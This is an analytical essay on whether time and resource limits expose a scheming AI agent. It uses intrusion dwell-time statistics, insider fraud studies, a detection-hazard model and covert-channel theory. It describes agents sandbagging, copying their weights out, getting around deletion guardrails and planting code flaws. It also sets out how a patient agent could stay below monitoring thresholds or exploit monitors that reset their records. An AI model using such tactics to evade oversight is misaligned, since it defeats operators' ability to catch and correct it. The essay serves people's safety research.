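# Do time and resource limits force a scheming AI agent into detectable behavior?

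## What would it mean for a limit to expose a scheming AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results. A coding agent might have two hours and two million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) to repair the login page of an online shop. It might also secretly aim to leave a flaw in the code for later use. Hiding the flaw carefully may take more time than the agent has, but rushing might leave something odd for a reviewer to find. Does the two-hour limit make the flaw easier to catch? If it does, that would be convenient for operators, because they can set a limit without understanding what goes on inside the model.

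The case is invented but plausible. In simulations from 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models covertly changing code while acting as agents. Outside the laboratory, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or something close to it. None was catastrophic. Their count includes agents that disobeyed openly and is limited to cases that somebody noticed and posted about, so it is poor evidence of how often agents get away with hidden harm.

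### Terms

Scheming means that an AI pursues aims its operators would reject and hides that it is doing so. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use much the same definition. The annotation guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, defines scheming more narrowly, requiring the agent to have a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power and to deliberately hide what it is doing. The coding agent above is scheming in the broad sense, whatever the purpose of the flaw. The broad sense suits a question about detection because a reviewer sees the flaw but has to guess at the motive.

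An agent is untrusted if its operators cannot rule out that it is scheming, though it may well be harmless. Covert sabotage is harm done under cover of assigned work and meant to go unnoticed. It includes a flaw deliberately planted in a shop's login page, even if no catastrophe follows, but not an accidental bug. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on its model Claude Opus 4.6, instead covers tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, and it includes harm that a model does inadvertently. A monitor is a person, a program or another AI model that reviews an agent's activity and can raise an alarm.

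Three more terms come from computer security. Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access to its discovery. Reed (2023) explains that the figure security firms publish each year is a median, in days. Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). Going "low and slow" instead means spreading harmful activity thinly over a long period so that no part of it stands out.

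An operator can limit an agent in four ways. A time limit caps the elapsed time. A compute limit caps tokens, and therefore how much the model can read, write and reason. An action limit caps the commands, edits or requests the agent may make, either in total or per minute. A data-transfer limit caps how much data the agent can move into or out of the systems it works on. An agent's budget is the amount of time, tokens or actions it may use on a task. A limit is binding if it changes what the agent does.

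### Four premises

The argument that limits expose a scheming agent has four premises:

1. The harm needs a certain amount of work.
2. The limit compresses that work into less time or fewer steps.
3. Compressed work is more conspicuous.
4. Someone notices, and responds in time.

All four have to hold for the same agent on the same task, and each can fail for its own reasons.

Some harm takes almost no work. Deleting a file can take a single command, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found coding agents that got around guardrails against deletion and destroyed important files. Other kinds of harm take less work than behaving honestly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists eight routes by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. One is sandbagging on safety research, which includes not exerting full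 effort. A model can do this under any time or resource limit, and a tight limit gives it an excuse.

Another route on the same list is for the model to copy its own weights, the numbers that make it up, to outside computers and run there unsupervised. That would take a lot of work, so the premise about work looks sound here. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out complex long-term plans, and that these limits made ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring. But these are limits of skill. A later model may not have them, and a time or resource budget would then have to make such harm just as difficult.

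The limit may also fail to put the agent under time pressure. If the login repair takes the agent 70 minutes and the flaw takes another ten, a two-hour limit leaves 40 minutes to spare, and the agent has no reason to hurry. The work may also be finished before the clock starts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual intrusion review from Google's security firm Mandiant, describes criminal groups that break in and then hand their access to a second group. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance. Someone who timed only the second group would badly underestimate the work behind the attack.

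The argument also assumes that a monitor can tell hurried work from ordinary work. Speed alone doesn't guarantee this. CrowdStrike (2026) described intrusions that moved through trusted accounts and blended into normal activity in the same year that the average breakout time fell to 29 minutes.

CrowdStrike reported a 65% gain in speed, which implies that the 2024 average was about 48 minutes. The intruders therefore became about 19 minutes faster, apparently without becoming easier to detect. A cap on actions may even make monitoring harder, because fewer steps leave less to review. Anthropic had argued that models its researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so without subtlety, but according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it became less confident of this after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

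Finally, somebody has to act on what the monitor detects. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes security teams that hunt for high-impact attacks and miss the minor infections that come first, and organisations that keep logs for 90 days even though some intruders stay for more than a year. A tight limit can make this worse, since a fast attack also gives the defender less time to respond. The planted flaw leaves more time, because the monitor has until the shop starts using the new code, which may be days after the agent's two hours are up.

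Anthropic's August report makes an argument that resembles these premises but depends on the agent making repeated attempts, not on its being hurried. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a model that tries to do harm will probably try several times, many of the attempts will fall where Anthropic is monitoring, the company will probably detect at least one, and it can then mitigate the harm. The argument covers only reversible threats from internal use, and leaves out diffuse sandbagging. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over ten attempts, but only 19% over two. So a limit that makes an agent try less often would weaken Anthropic's argument, even if it made each attempt slightly easier to spot.

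### Preventing, exposing and postponing

A limit can prevent, expose or postpone the harm the coding agent plans, and the claim under test is only that limits expose it. A limit prevents the harm if the agent runs out of time before it finishes the flaw. It exposes the harm if the agent rushes and a monitor catches what it would otherwise have missed. It postpones the harm if the agent does an honest repair now and waits for a task with looser limits.

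A little notation keeps them apart. Let *a* be the chance that the agent attempts sabotage on a task, *f* the chance that it finishes an attempt, and *d* the chance that someone catches a finished attempt in time. Ignoring half-finished attempts, which a monitor might also catch, the chance of unnoticed sabotage on that task is

*a* × *f* × (1 − *d*).

Prevention lowers *f*. Exposure raises *d*. Postponement lowers *a* on this task and may raise it on a later one.

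Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent without a limit attempts sabotage on 50 tasks out of 100 and finishes it on 40, and that the monitor catches 4 of those 40, leaving 36 unnoticed. Under a limit, the agent attempts sabotage on 25 tasks and finishes it on 10, and the monitor catches 1. Unnoticed sabotage has fallen from 36 cases to 9, which is an improvement, but the monitor still catches one finished attempt in ten. The operator sees only that alarms have dropped from 4 to 1, and cannot tell from that whether the agent is harmless, is being stopped by the limit, or is waiting for a better opportunity.

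Anthropic discusses the possibility that a misaligned model would wait. Such a model might decide that it must not get caught, and then either do nothing or act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months. The company thought this very unlikely in models at or below the frontier of February 2026, reasoning that some intermediate failure would have revealed the strategy.

The idea of restraining an AI by limiting its resources predates today's agents. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term "stunting" for limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on hardware that is slow or short on memory. He warned that an AI stunted too little might find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software. He thought stunting could play a supporting role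 during development by slowing an AI's growth and letting its developers test it at different levels of ability.

Stunting in this sense is a way to prevent dangerous behavior. To expose it, Bostrom described a separate device, the tripwire, which runs diagnostic tests on the system and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. One of his examples was monitoring the system's resource use for unexpected patterns. The claim about scheming agents combines the two ideas, since the limit itself has to make the agent behave detectably. Bostrom's warning about tripwires therefore applies to limits too. If impatient managers simply switch the system back on after an alarm, they have gained no safety. His doubts about whether any tripwire could contain a full superintelligence apply less directly, because a coding agent on a two-hour job is much less capable.

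### Human intruders as a comparison

There are few records of operators catching scheming agents under different limits, but many records of human intruders. Mandiant's 2026 review draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in a single year. Intruders also face a version of the agent's choice between speed and secrecy. Kutscher described criminals who went for immediate impact, and spies and insiders who went for extreme persistence. These records are therefore a sensible place to check whether hurrying gives people away.

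The comparison with outside intruders can mislead because an agent already has legitimate access. An intruder has to break in and then move between machines, and defenders can look for both. The coding agent doesn't have to do either, because its operators gave it the files and editing them is its job, so breakout time has no clear counterpart. Insiders are a closer match, including the North Korean IT workers whose cases had a median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's investigations. Data on outsiders probably overstates how much an agent's monitor could notice.

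An agent can also be one of many copies. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists among the advantages of digital minds that they could be duplicated arbitrarily and that some could share memories. A limit on each copy may not limit what the copies do together. If each session lasts two hours but the same model runs in the next one, it is unclear what dwell time should measure. Copying also helps the defender, because an operator can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and compare the results, which is impossible with a human intruder. If one copy is caught planting a flaw, the operator has reason to distrust all the others.

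## How long do human intruders and insiders stay hidden?

Human intruders typically stay hidden for between two days and more than a year, depending on the type of intruder and the source of the estimate. Criminals in a hurry are mostly at the short end, which may be evidence that a time limit would expose a scheming agent. But the figures come from investigations that security firms run for paying clients, and a short dwell time doesn't always mean that a defender caught the intruder.

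### Criminals, spies and the 14-day median

Mandiant put the global median dwell time at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days the year before but down from 146 days in 2015. The 14-day median combines very different kinds of intruder. Espionage cases and North Korean IT worker cases each had a median of 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives its users a lasting way back into a network, averaged 393 days.

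Mandiant has offered two different explanations for the recent rise. Kutscher wrote that it probably reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses. In its longer report, Mandiant attributed it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which would mean that spies hid no better than before and the firm saw more of them. Consistent with this, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

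Dwell time also depends on how an intrusion is discovered. The victim may find it, someone outside may report it, or the intruder may announce it. Intruders who use ransomware announce themselves so that they can demand money to restore the files the software has encrypted. The table shows Mandiant's figures for the share of intrusions discovered by each route in 2025, alongside the 2024 dwell times for each route from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

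| Who first gave notice | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% | 10 days |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% | 26 days |
| The intruder | 14% | 44% | 5 days |

Ransomware victims learned of the intrusion from the intruder slightly more often than they discovered it themselves. Cases that the intruder announced also had the shortest dwell time. In these cases, the intruder finished the attack undetected and then demanded a ransom.

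Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Those cases account for only about 6 of the 14 percentage points in the table's bottom row. The rest presumably came from other kinds of extortion, such as threats to publish stolen data.

Help Net Security also gives 2025 dwell times of about nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Kutscher's 2024 figure for outside reports was 26 days, but Help Net Security describes the 25 days as a rise from 11, which was the 2024 median for all cases. Both groups therefore came to light about a day sooner than in 2024. The overall median still rose by three days, even though the share of cases found by the victim grew from 43% to 52%.

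The overall median can rise while the medians for the two largest groups of cases fall, because neither group's median reflects changes around the overall median of 14 days. That figure is above the median for cases that victims found themselves and below the median for cases that outsiders reported. Mandiant does report that slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week and that more lasted between one week and six months. Still, the overall median is a poor guide to whether intruders are getting easier to catch, since it can move in the opposite direction from both groups' medians.

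Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 10 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025, even though the median hand-off time between criminal groups had fallen from hours to seconds, as the previous section described. This is only weak evidence that haste doesn't lead to discovery, because hand-offs occurred in just 9% of the 2025 investigations, too few to move the median much. A quick hand-off also may not mean a rushed intrusion. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the group taking over began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection, then went on to destroy the victim's backups and deploy ransomware.

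### Why Sophos counts three days

*Nowhere, man* (2026), a review by the security firm Sophos, gives a median of three days for how long intruders stayed hidden. It covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, nearly the same period as Mandiant's 14-day median.

Sophos and Mandiant see different victims. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos' cases, while Mandiant's figures come from investigations of targeted attacks. Sophos also combines cases from two services. In 69% of its cases, it was already monitoring the customer's systems under contract, and intruders stayed hidden for a median of two days. The rest were incident response cases, in which clients call for help once something seems wrong, and the median was five days.

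Sophos' account of the trend is confusing. In its press release, reproduced in MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), Sophos said the median dwell time had declined to three days, but Sophos (2025) had given two days for 2024. In the full 2026 review, Sophos wrote that dwell time had "stabilized" at three days, then called this a decrease in the next sentence.

The decrease the review documents is in incident response cases, where the median fell by 29% to five days. Tech-ish, a technology news site, gave a median of seven days for the same group in 2024, which is consistent with that drop. Intruders were therefore detected sooner in one of the two services, but the median for all cases rose from two days to three.

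The two-day figure was a poor baseline anyway. In 2025 Sophos reported that the median had dropped from four days to two, and attributed this largely to adding its monitoring customers to the data. In the 2026 data the median rose to three days, but that data also included cases from Secureworks, which Sophos had bought in February 2025. Because the set of clients changed both times, these medians aren't good evidence of a trend in criminals' behavior.

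A change in how a firm charges can affect which cases it sees. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, usually to steal money. The company suspects the increase came from its new hourly service, which lets customers pay for small investigations they would previously have skipped.

### What dwell time leaves out

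To see how far the mix of intruders can move the median time they stay hidden, suppose a security firm investigates nine intrusions a year, some by criminals and some by spies.

| | Criminals (days hidden) | Spies (days hidden) | Median of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 14, 20 | 110, 134 | 10 days |
| Year two | 2, 3, 6, 14, 20 | 100, 110, 134, 150 | 20 days |

Criminals stayed hidden for a median of six days and spies for a median of 122 days in both years. The firm's headline figure has doubled because its cases include two more spies and two fewer criminals. Intruders have not become better at hiding, and defenders are as good at finding them as before.

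Now suppose that in year two there were three more spies whom nobody found, each already inside for longer than 110 days. The firm's data would omit them, but including them would raise the median over all twelve intrusions from 20 days to 105. No one knows how many real cases like this exist, but leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is, especially for the intruders who hide best. Mandiant's 122-day figure covers only spies who were eventually found. Records of scheming agents also leave out the ones nobody caught.

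The start of an intrusion can be as hard to establish as the end, because investigators need logs that go back far enough. Half of Mandiant's espionage cases lasted at least 122 days. In those cases, under the common policy of keeping logs for 90 days, the record of the break-in would have expired before anyone looked for it. In an average BRICKSTORM case, 90 days of logs would cover less than a quarter of the intruder's stay.

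Sophos often found less than that. Missing logs were among the most common problems in its cases. Retention failures had doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that by default keep records for only seven days or, in some cases, 24 hours. When early evidence is gone, investigators have to date the break-in from the oldest surviving trace. If that trace is later than the real entry, the dwell time they record is too short.

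In principle, the operator of an AI agent can avoid this problem. The operator of the coding agent on the shop's login page knows to the second when its session began and can keep the whole transcript. But if the operator deletes transcripts after 90 days and discovers the flaw in the fifth month, they can no longer check what else the agent did on the afternoon it planted the flaw.

Mandiant and Sophos both sell detection, so they have a commercial interest in these numbers, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias them. The companies could cite a falling median as evidence that their products work, or a rising one as evidence that customers need more detection.

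I'd be a poor buyer of the comparison between Sophos' two services, though, and so would most statisticians.

Customers who pay for constant monitoring may run tighter networks in other ways. Constant monitoring also catches, within a day or two, minor intrusions that would never have led anyone to call an incident response team. The median of two days against five could arise because monitoring works or because monitored customers report smaller cases.

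### Insiders

Employees resemble an AI agent more closely than outside intruders do. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data got hired under false identities, and Help Net Security notes that several stayed for more than a year. Kutscher says their purpose was to earn revenue for the state, so many may have spent most of their time doing the job they were hired for, leaving a monitor little to notice.

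Fraud by bank employees is a better match for covert sabotage, because the employee hides the harm in ordinary work. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined such fraud in the US financial sector. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the project with the US Secret Service (Software Engineering Institute, *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector*, 2012).

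Infosecurity Magazine's *Accountants are good at fraud* reports that the study covered 80 fraud cases since 2005. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds, and all but one of those cases ended in a conviction. Outsiders committed the other 13, which the researchers included for an informal comparison.

The insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years, on average, before the fraud began, and their apparently honest record gave little sign of it. The fraud then went undetected for an average of 32 months. That is roughly 970 days, compared with Mandiant's 14 for network intrusions, although an average over convicted fraudsters and a median over hacked companies aren't directly comparable.

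Carnegie Mellon University's slide deck *Managing The Insider Threat* (2013) lists as its first finding that criminals who took a "low and slow" approach did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The average loss was $382,750 for frauds that ended before the 32-month mark, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Dark Reading's *Insider Financial Fraud Largely Unsophisticated, But Costly* gives an average of $479,000 for longer frauds, which is about 25% more.

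These loss figures are weaker support for "low and slow" than they look, because the study sorts frauds by how long they lasted, not by how much the employee took each month. The long frauds therefore escaped detection for longer by definition. If two clerks each stole $12,800 a month, a routine audit might by luck catch one after 30 months, with $384,000 gone, and the other after 37.5 months, with $480,000 gone. Those losses nearly match the study's averages, even though both clerks stole at the same pace.

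CU Times' *Effects of Cons Linger* (2017) describes a larger set of embezzlement cases. The insurer Hiscox reviewed nearly 400 that were in US federal courts and were active or became public in 2016. Schemes that ran for at least five years cost $2.2 million on average, and those that ran for at least ten years cost $5.4 million. The average loss a little more than doubled when the minimum duration doubled, which is roughly what steady theft would produce. Embezzlers who stay hidden longer clearly steal more, but we again can't tell from these totals whether stealing slowly is what kept them hidden.

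The insiders in the bank study mostly used unsophisticated methods, according to Dark Reading. They lasted 32 months on legitimate access and routine work, apparently without elaborate concealment. This may weaken the argument that limits expose scheming, because if hiding takes an insider so little effort, cutting the time available for it may not change much. However, the frauds needed months or years to add up, and an agent with a single two-hour session doesn't have that long.

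### Pace or purpose?

In these records, intruders who move fast tend to be discovered soon, and patient ones tend to stay hidden longer. But ransomware criminals and spies also have different goals. However carefully criminals break in, they eventually have to contact the victim to demand a ransom, while spies have to avoid contact to succeed. Giving the criminals six more months wouldn't change their need to reveal the intrusion.

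Better detection may also make intruders hurry. John Shier of Sophos made this point in ITPro's *Shrinking cyber attack “dwell times” highlight growing war of attrition*, describing how experienced ransomware criminals sped up their noisy attacks as defenses improved. The article reported that ransomware dwell time had fallen from ten days to five. If good defenders make criminals hurry, fast intrusions will have short dwell times even where hurrying doesn't make them easier to detect.

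Sophos suggests that pressure to outrun defenders may lead attackers to "make more noise than they might want or intend", which would make them easier to detect. The claim that time and resource limits would expose a scheming AI agent relies on the same reasoning, but Sophos offered it only as a possibility and didn't measure how much noise hurried attackers make.

Some of its other figures allow a rough check. Intruders often target Active Directory, which manages accounts and permissions on most Windows networks. They took a median of 11 hours to make their first attempt on it in 2024, and 3.4 hours in the 2026 review. The time from that attempt to detection grew by 16%.

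If the extra speed had no effect on when defenders noticed, intruders would reach Active Directory 7.6 hours earlier and defenders would find them at the same time as before, so the gap between the two events would grow by 7.6 hours. That is an increase of about 12% if detection comes after three days and about 21% if it comes after two. The actual increase, 16%, lies between these figures. This comparison gives no sign that faster intruders were detected sooner, but it can't rule out a modest effect, because subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate and the set of clients had changed.

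The intruders' actions seem to have mattered more. Sophos found that data theft took place about 79 hours into an attack and less than two hours before detection. The theft may have set off an alarm, or the criminals may have done something even more obvious straight afterwards. Either way, they went unnoticed for about three days and had already stolen the data by the time anyone detected them.

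Criminals in a hurry can also be careful about timing. They deployed 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. If the working day runs from eight to six, nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week, so chance would explain much of this pattern but not all.

The correlation even reverses depending on who is watching. Among the 2024 incident response cases, Sophos reported a median time to detection of 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for everything else, as one would expect if loud, fast attacks are found first. Among its monitoring customers, ransomware took 3 days to detect and everything else took 1 day. Testing whether haste itself exposes intruders would require comparing intruders who have the same aim and face the same defenders, but only some of whom are short of time.

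## When does working faster make detection more likely?

In incident records, an intruder's pace is hard to separate from its purpose. A mathematical model can separate them by holding the goal and defences fixed and changing only the time available. In such a model, a tight enough deadline makes detection more likely if actions become more conspicuous as the pace rises. If every action carries the same risk at any pace, a short deadline makes detection less likely because the intruder leaves sooner.

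### A model with a safest duration

The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An intruder needs *W* actions to reach its goal and spreads them evenly over *T* days. The detection hazard is the chance per day that defenders discover an intruder they have so far missed. Suppose that it equals

*a* + *b*(*W*/*T*)ᵖ.

Here *a* is the baseline hazard, the risk an intruder runs just by being present. Earlier, *a* was the chance of an attempt. The other term is the risk from activity, where *W*/*T* is the number of actions per day, *b* is how sensitive the defenders are to activity, and *p* is how steeply the risk climbs with the pace.

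Over the whole stay, the hazard adds up to

*H* = *aT* + *bW*ᵖ*T*¹⁻ᵖ,

and the chance that defenders discover the intruder before it leaves is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

When *p* is above 1, a longer stay increases the risk from presence but reduces the risk from activity. The slope of *H* with respect to *T* is *a* − (*p* − 1)*b*(*W*/*T*)ᵖ. Setting this to zero gives the safest duration in days, *W* times the *p*-th root of (*p* − 1)*b*/*a*.

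If *W* = 100, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.0001 and *p* = 2, the safest duration is 100 × √0.01, or 10 days.

| Days taken | Actions per day | Hazard from presence | Hazard from activity | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 41% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 28% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 64% |

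A two-day limit raises the chance of detection from 18% to 41%, and a one-day limit raises it to 64%. A 30-day limit changes nothing, because the intruder was going to leave after ten days. A limit raises the chance of detection only if it is shorter than the safest duration. Operators will have trouble working out that duration, because it grows in proportion to *W*, the amount of work the hidden harm needs, which they don't know.

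The baseline hazard, the risk of being discovered even while inactive, gives an intruder a reason to leave. *The 4th in the 5th*, an undated essay from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that anything an attacker does after a break-in can lead to discovery, "including doing nothing", because defenders get lucky, install new monitoring or replace the machine the attacker was using.

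An AI agent with legitimate access probably has a much lower baseline hazard, since its presence surprises nobody. If *a* falls to 0.0001, the safest duration becomes 100 days and the chance of detection falls to 2%. A 30-day limit would then force the agent to work faster than is safest, but would raise that chance only to about 3.6%. A one-day limit would still raise it to 63%. So more time limits would force an agent to speed up, but a loose one would add little to its chance of detection.

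Weak monitoring shortens the safest duration. If *b* is a hundredth of its original value and *a* is back at 0.01, the safest duration is a single day, so a two-day limit is useless. *PowerAlert* (2017), which describes a system that checks computers for tampering by measuring their power use, includes a simulated game with a similar result. When the defender checks rarely, the attacker does best by working fast, because speed adds little risk. The attacker has to trade speed against risk only once the checks become frequent.

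The intruder may also respond to a limit by attempting less. With the original numbers and one day to work, it could keep its risk of detection at 18% by taking about 44 actions instead of 100. The limit would then prevent some harm without making detection more likely.

### If each action carries the same risk

If *p* = 1, the total hazard becomes *aT* + *bW*, and the risk from activity no longer depends on time. Setting *b* to 0.001 keeps ten actions a day as risky as before. A ten-day stay still has an 18% chance of detection, but a two-day stay has 11% and a one-day stay 10%. The intruder therefore does best to finish as quickly as it can, and a time limit doesn't make detection more likely.

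The value of *p* depends on both the monitor and the work. Suppose a reviewer reads every change to the online shop's code and has the same chance of spotting each bad line. That chance is the same whether the agent wrote the lines in ten minutes or two hours, so *p* is 1. An alarm that goes off when an agent issues too many commands per minute pushes *p* above 1 because it responds to pace. Hurrying also pushes *p* above 1 if it causes the agent to make more mistakes per line, because the reviewer then has more to find.

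With *p* = 2 and the original numbers, each action has a 0.1% chance of exposing the intruder at ten actions a day and a 1% chance at a hundred a day. This tenfold increase represents the premise that compressed work is more conspicuous. Recorded Future's essay doesn't support that premise, because it describes spies as risking detection each time they collect data, which is equally consistent with *p* = 1.

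Real monitors probably don't have a single exponent. A rate alarm is triggered only above a threshold, so a limit that doubles the agent's pace may have no effect on the chance of detection at some starting paces and raise it sharply at others.

### The square-root law

Some theory supports the choice of *p* = 2. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied how much one person can transmit by radio without a listener noticing any transmission. Alice sends Bob a message while Willie, the warden, listens. All the channels carry random noise. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook, and Willie knows how strong the noise normally is.

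Willie takes *n* readings of a noisy channel and has to decide whether Alice is sending Bob a message. Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while Willie does barely better than guessing. If her message grows faster than √*n*, over a long enough period either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to reliably decode what she sent.

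The square root arises because the evidence from a weak signal grows with the square of the signal's power. Let *s* be the power of Alice's signal and *v* the power of the noise. When the signal is weak, each reading gives Willie evidence of about *s*²/4*v*² in relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Over *n* readings the evidence adds up to *ns*²/4*v*², so to keep it below a fixed level Alice has to shrink *s* in proportion to 1/√*n*. The length of her message is roughly proportional to *ns*, so it grows as √*n*.

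The hazard model gives the same scaling if *a* = 0 and *p* = 2. The total hazard is then *bW*²/*T*, and to keep it constant, an intruder can increase *W* only in proportion to the square root of *T*.

Suppose an agent's honest work takes an average of 1,000 commands a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 20, and each day's variation is independent. The standard deviation of the total is then 200 over 100 days and 100 over 25 days, because it grows with the square root of the number of days. If a monitor checks only totals and flags those more than half a standard deviation above average, the agent can hide 100 extra commands in 100 days but only 50 in 25 days.

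An agent that accepts the smaller total stays as well hidden as before, and can hide two extra commands a day instead of one. But if its plan needs all 100 extra commands, a short time limit exposes it. Over four days, the standard deviation of the total is only 40, so 100 extra commands would put the total 2.5 standard deviations above normal.

The calculation also depends on whether the monitor keeps its record when the time limit expires. If the agent gets four separate 25-day tasks and the monitor starts a new record for each, the agent can hide 50 commands per task, or 200 in all. That is twice as many as it could hide from a monitor that kept a single record for 100 days. A time limit that also resets the monitor's record may therefore let the agent hide more commands.

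### Stolen server time

*Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2020) applies the same kind of analysis to computing time, which is closer to what an AI agent might take. Willie sends jobs to a server and looks for unexplained delays in them, while Alice tries to run her own jobs on the server without his noticing. The question is how many jobs she can run undetected over *n* busy periods, which are stretches of time when the server always has at least one of Willie's jobs to do.

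The analysis rests on seven assumptions:

1. Willie's jobs arrive at random times, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).
2. The time each job takes is independent of the others.
3. Both sides know how job times are distributed.
4. The server handles jobs in order of arrival.
5. Once one of Alice's jobs has started, nothing can interrupt it.
6. Willie sees only when his own jobs arrive and finish.
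7. Alice sees the arrivals and departures of both sides' jobs.

Jiang and colleagues adopted the first four assumptions mainly to make the mathematics manageable. The fifth matters more because if Willie's jobs could interrupt Alice's, hers would not have to delay his, and he would have nothing to detect.

For one strategy and one common distribution of job times, the square-root law holds as long as Alice's jobs are on average less than twice as long as Willie's. Longer jobs cause more noticeable delays, so the number she can hide grows more slowly. If her jobs are four times as long as his, that number grows only as the fourth root of *n*. Ignoring constants, she could hide about 100 short jobs in 10,000 busy periods, but only about 10 of the long ones.

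Cutting Alice's time to a quarter leaves her half her capacity under the square-root law and 71% under the fourth-root law. The time limit therefore removes a smaller share of her capacity under the fourth-root law, where she can already hide little.

Better observation can restrict hidden work more than a time limit does. Jiang and colleagues describe a related model in which Alice's jobs arrive continuously. If Willie knows how many of his jobs the server handled in each busy period, she can hide a number proportional to √*n*, but if he knows how long each busy period lasted, she can hide only a fixed number, no matter how long the server runs. Once the server has run for a while, cutting its running time to a quarter would barely change that number.

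### Detectors that count instead of timing

A monitor can also ignore pace altogether by using a sequential test, in which it updates its evidence after each observation and stops as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used this method to catch port scanners, who try many addresses on a network in search of vulnerable servers. Most of their attempts fail because they don't know which addresses are in use.

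Jung and colleagues assumed that a harmless visitor's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. A failed attempt is then four times as likely to come from a scanner, so each failure multiplies the evidence by four, and each success divides it by four. They aimed to catch at least 99% of scanners with at most 1% false alarms, which puts the alarm threshold at 99. Three failures in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256 and sets off the alarm, however long the four attempts took.

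They tested the detector on 24 hours of traffic from each of two research laboratories and compared it with two existing systems. Snort, in its default setting, flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. Bro counted the addresses each source tried, with no such time window, and in this setup flagged a source at 20. These are the results from the larger laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley:

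| | Known scanners flagged (of 121) | Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | Harmless visitors flagged (of 2,811) | Average addresses reached before a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 14.1 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |

The results for suspected scanners make the sequential test look better than it should. Jung and colleagues classed a visitor as suspect largely because its connections failed, which is also what the test measures, and they admit that the argument is nearly circular. Bro's perfect score on known scanners also means little, because Bro's own alarms defined that group. The fairest comparison is between the sequential test and Snort on known scanners, of which the sequential test detected 121 and Snort detected 63.

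Snort presumably missed many of the other 58 because they probed too slowly for its 60-second window. A deadline that forced them to hurry would have exposed them to Snort, but it would not have helped the sequential test, which caught them all without one. Time limits are therefore most useful to an operator whose monitor detects only bursts of activity, and such an operator might do better to replace the monitor.

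Working slowly still helps evade a counting detector if the record is short. The test failed to flag 5 of 32 web worms (programs that spread by themselves) at Lawrence Berkeley and 6 of 51 at the other laboratory. Jung and colleagues attribute these misses to the worms scanning too slowly to make enough attempts before the 24-hour record ended. The detector also has to store every address each visitor has tried, which takes a lot of memory on a busy network.

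Other sequential tests do use pace as their evidence. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes one that tracks how quickly a machine starts connections to new destinations. An attacker that has to spread quickly is therefore easier for this test to catch.

Port scanning is easy to detect because scanners behave so differently from normal visitors. Jung and colleagues calculate that if 40% of a scanner's attempts succeeded instead of 20%, the test would need 11.8 observations on average, up from 5.4. Extending their formula gives about 160 observations for a scanner that succeeds 70% of the time and about 610 for one that succeeds 75% of the time. Halving the gap between the scanner's success rate and the normal 80% roughly quadruples the number of observations needed, which is the same quadratic relation that produces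 the square-root law.
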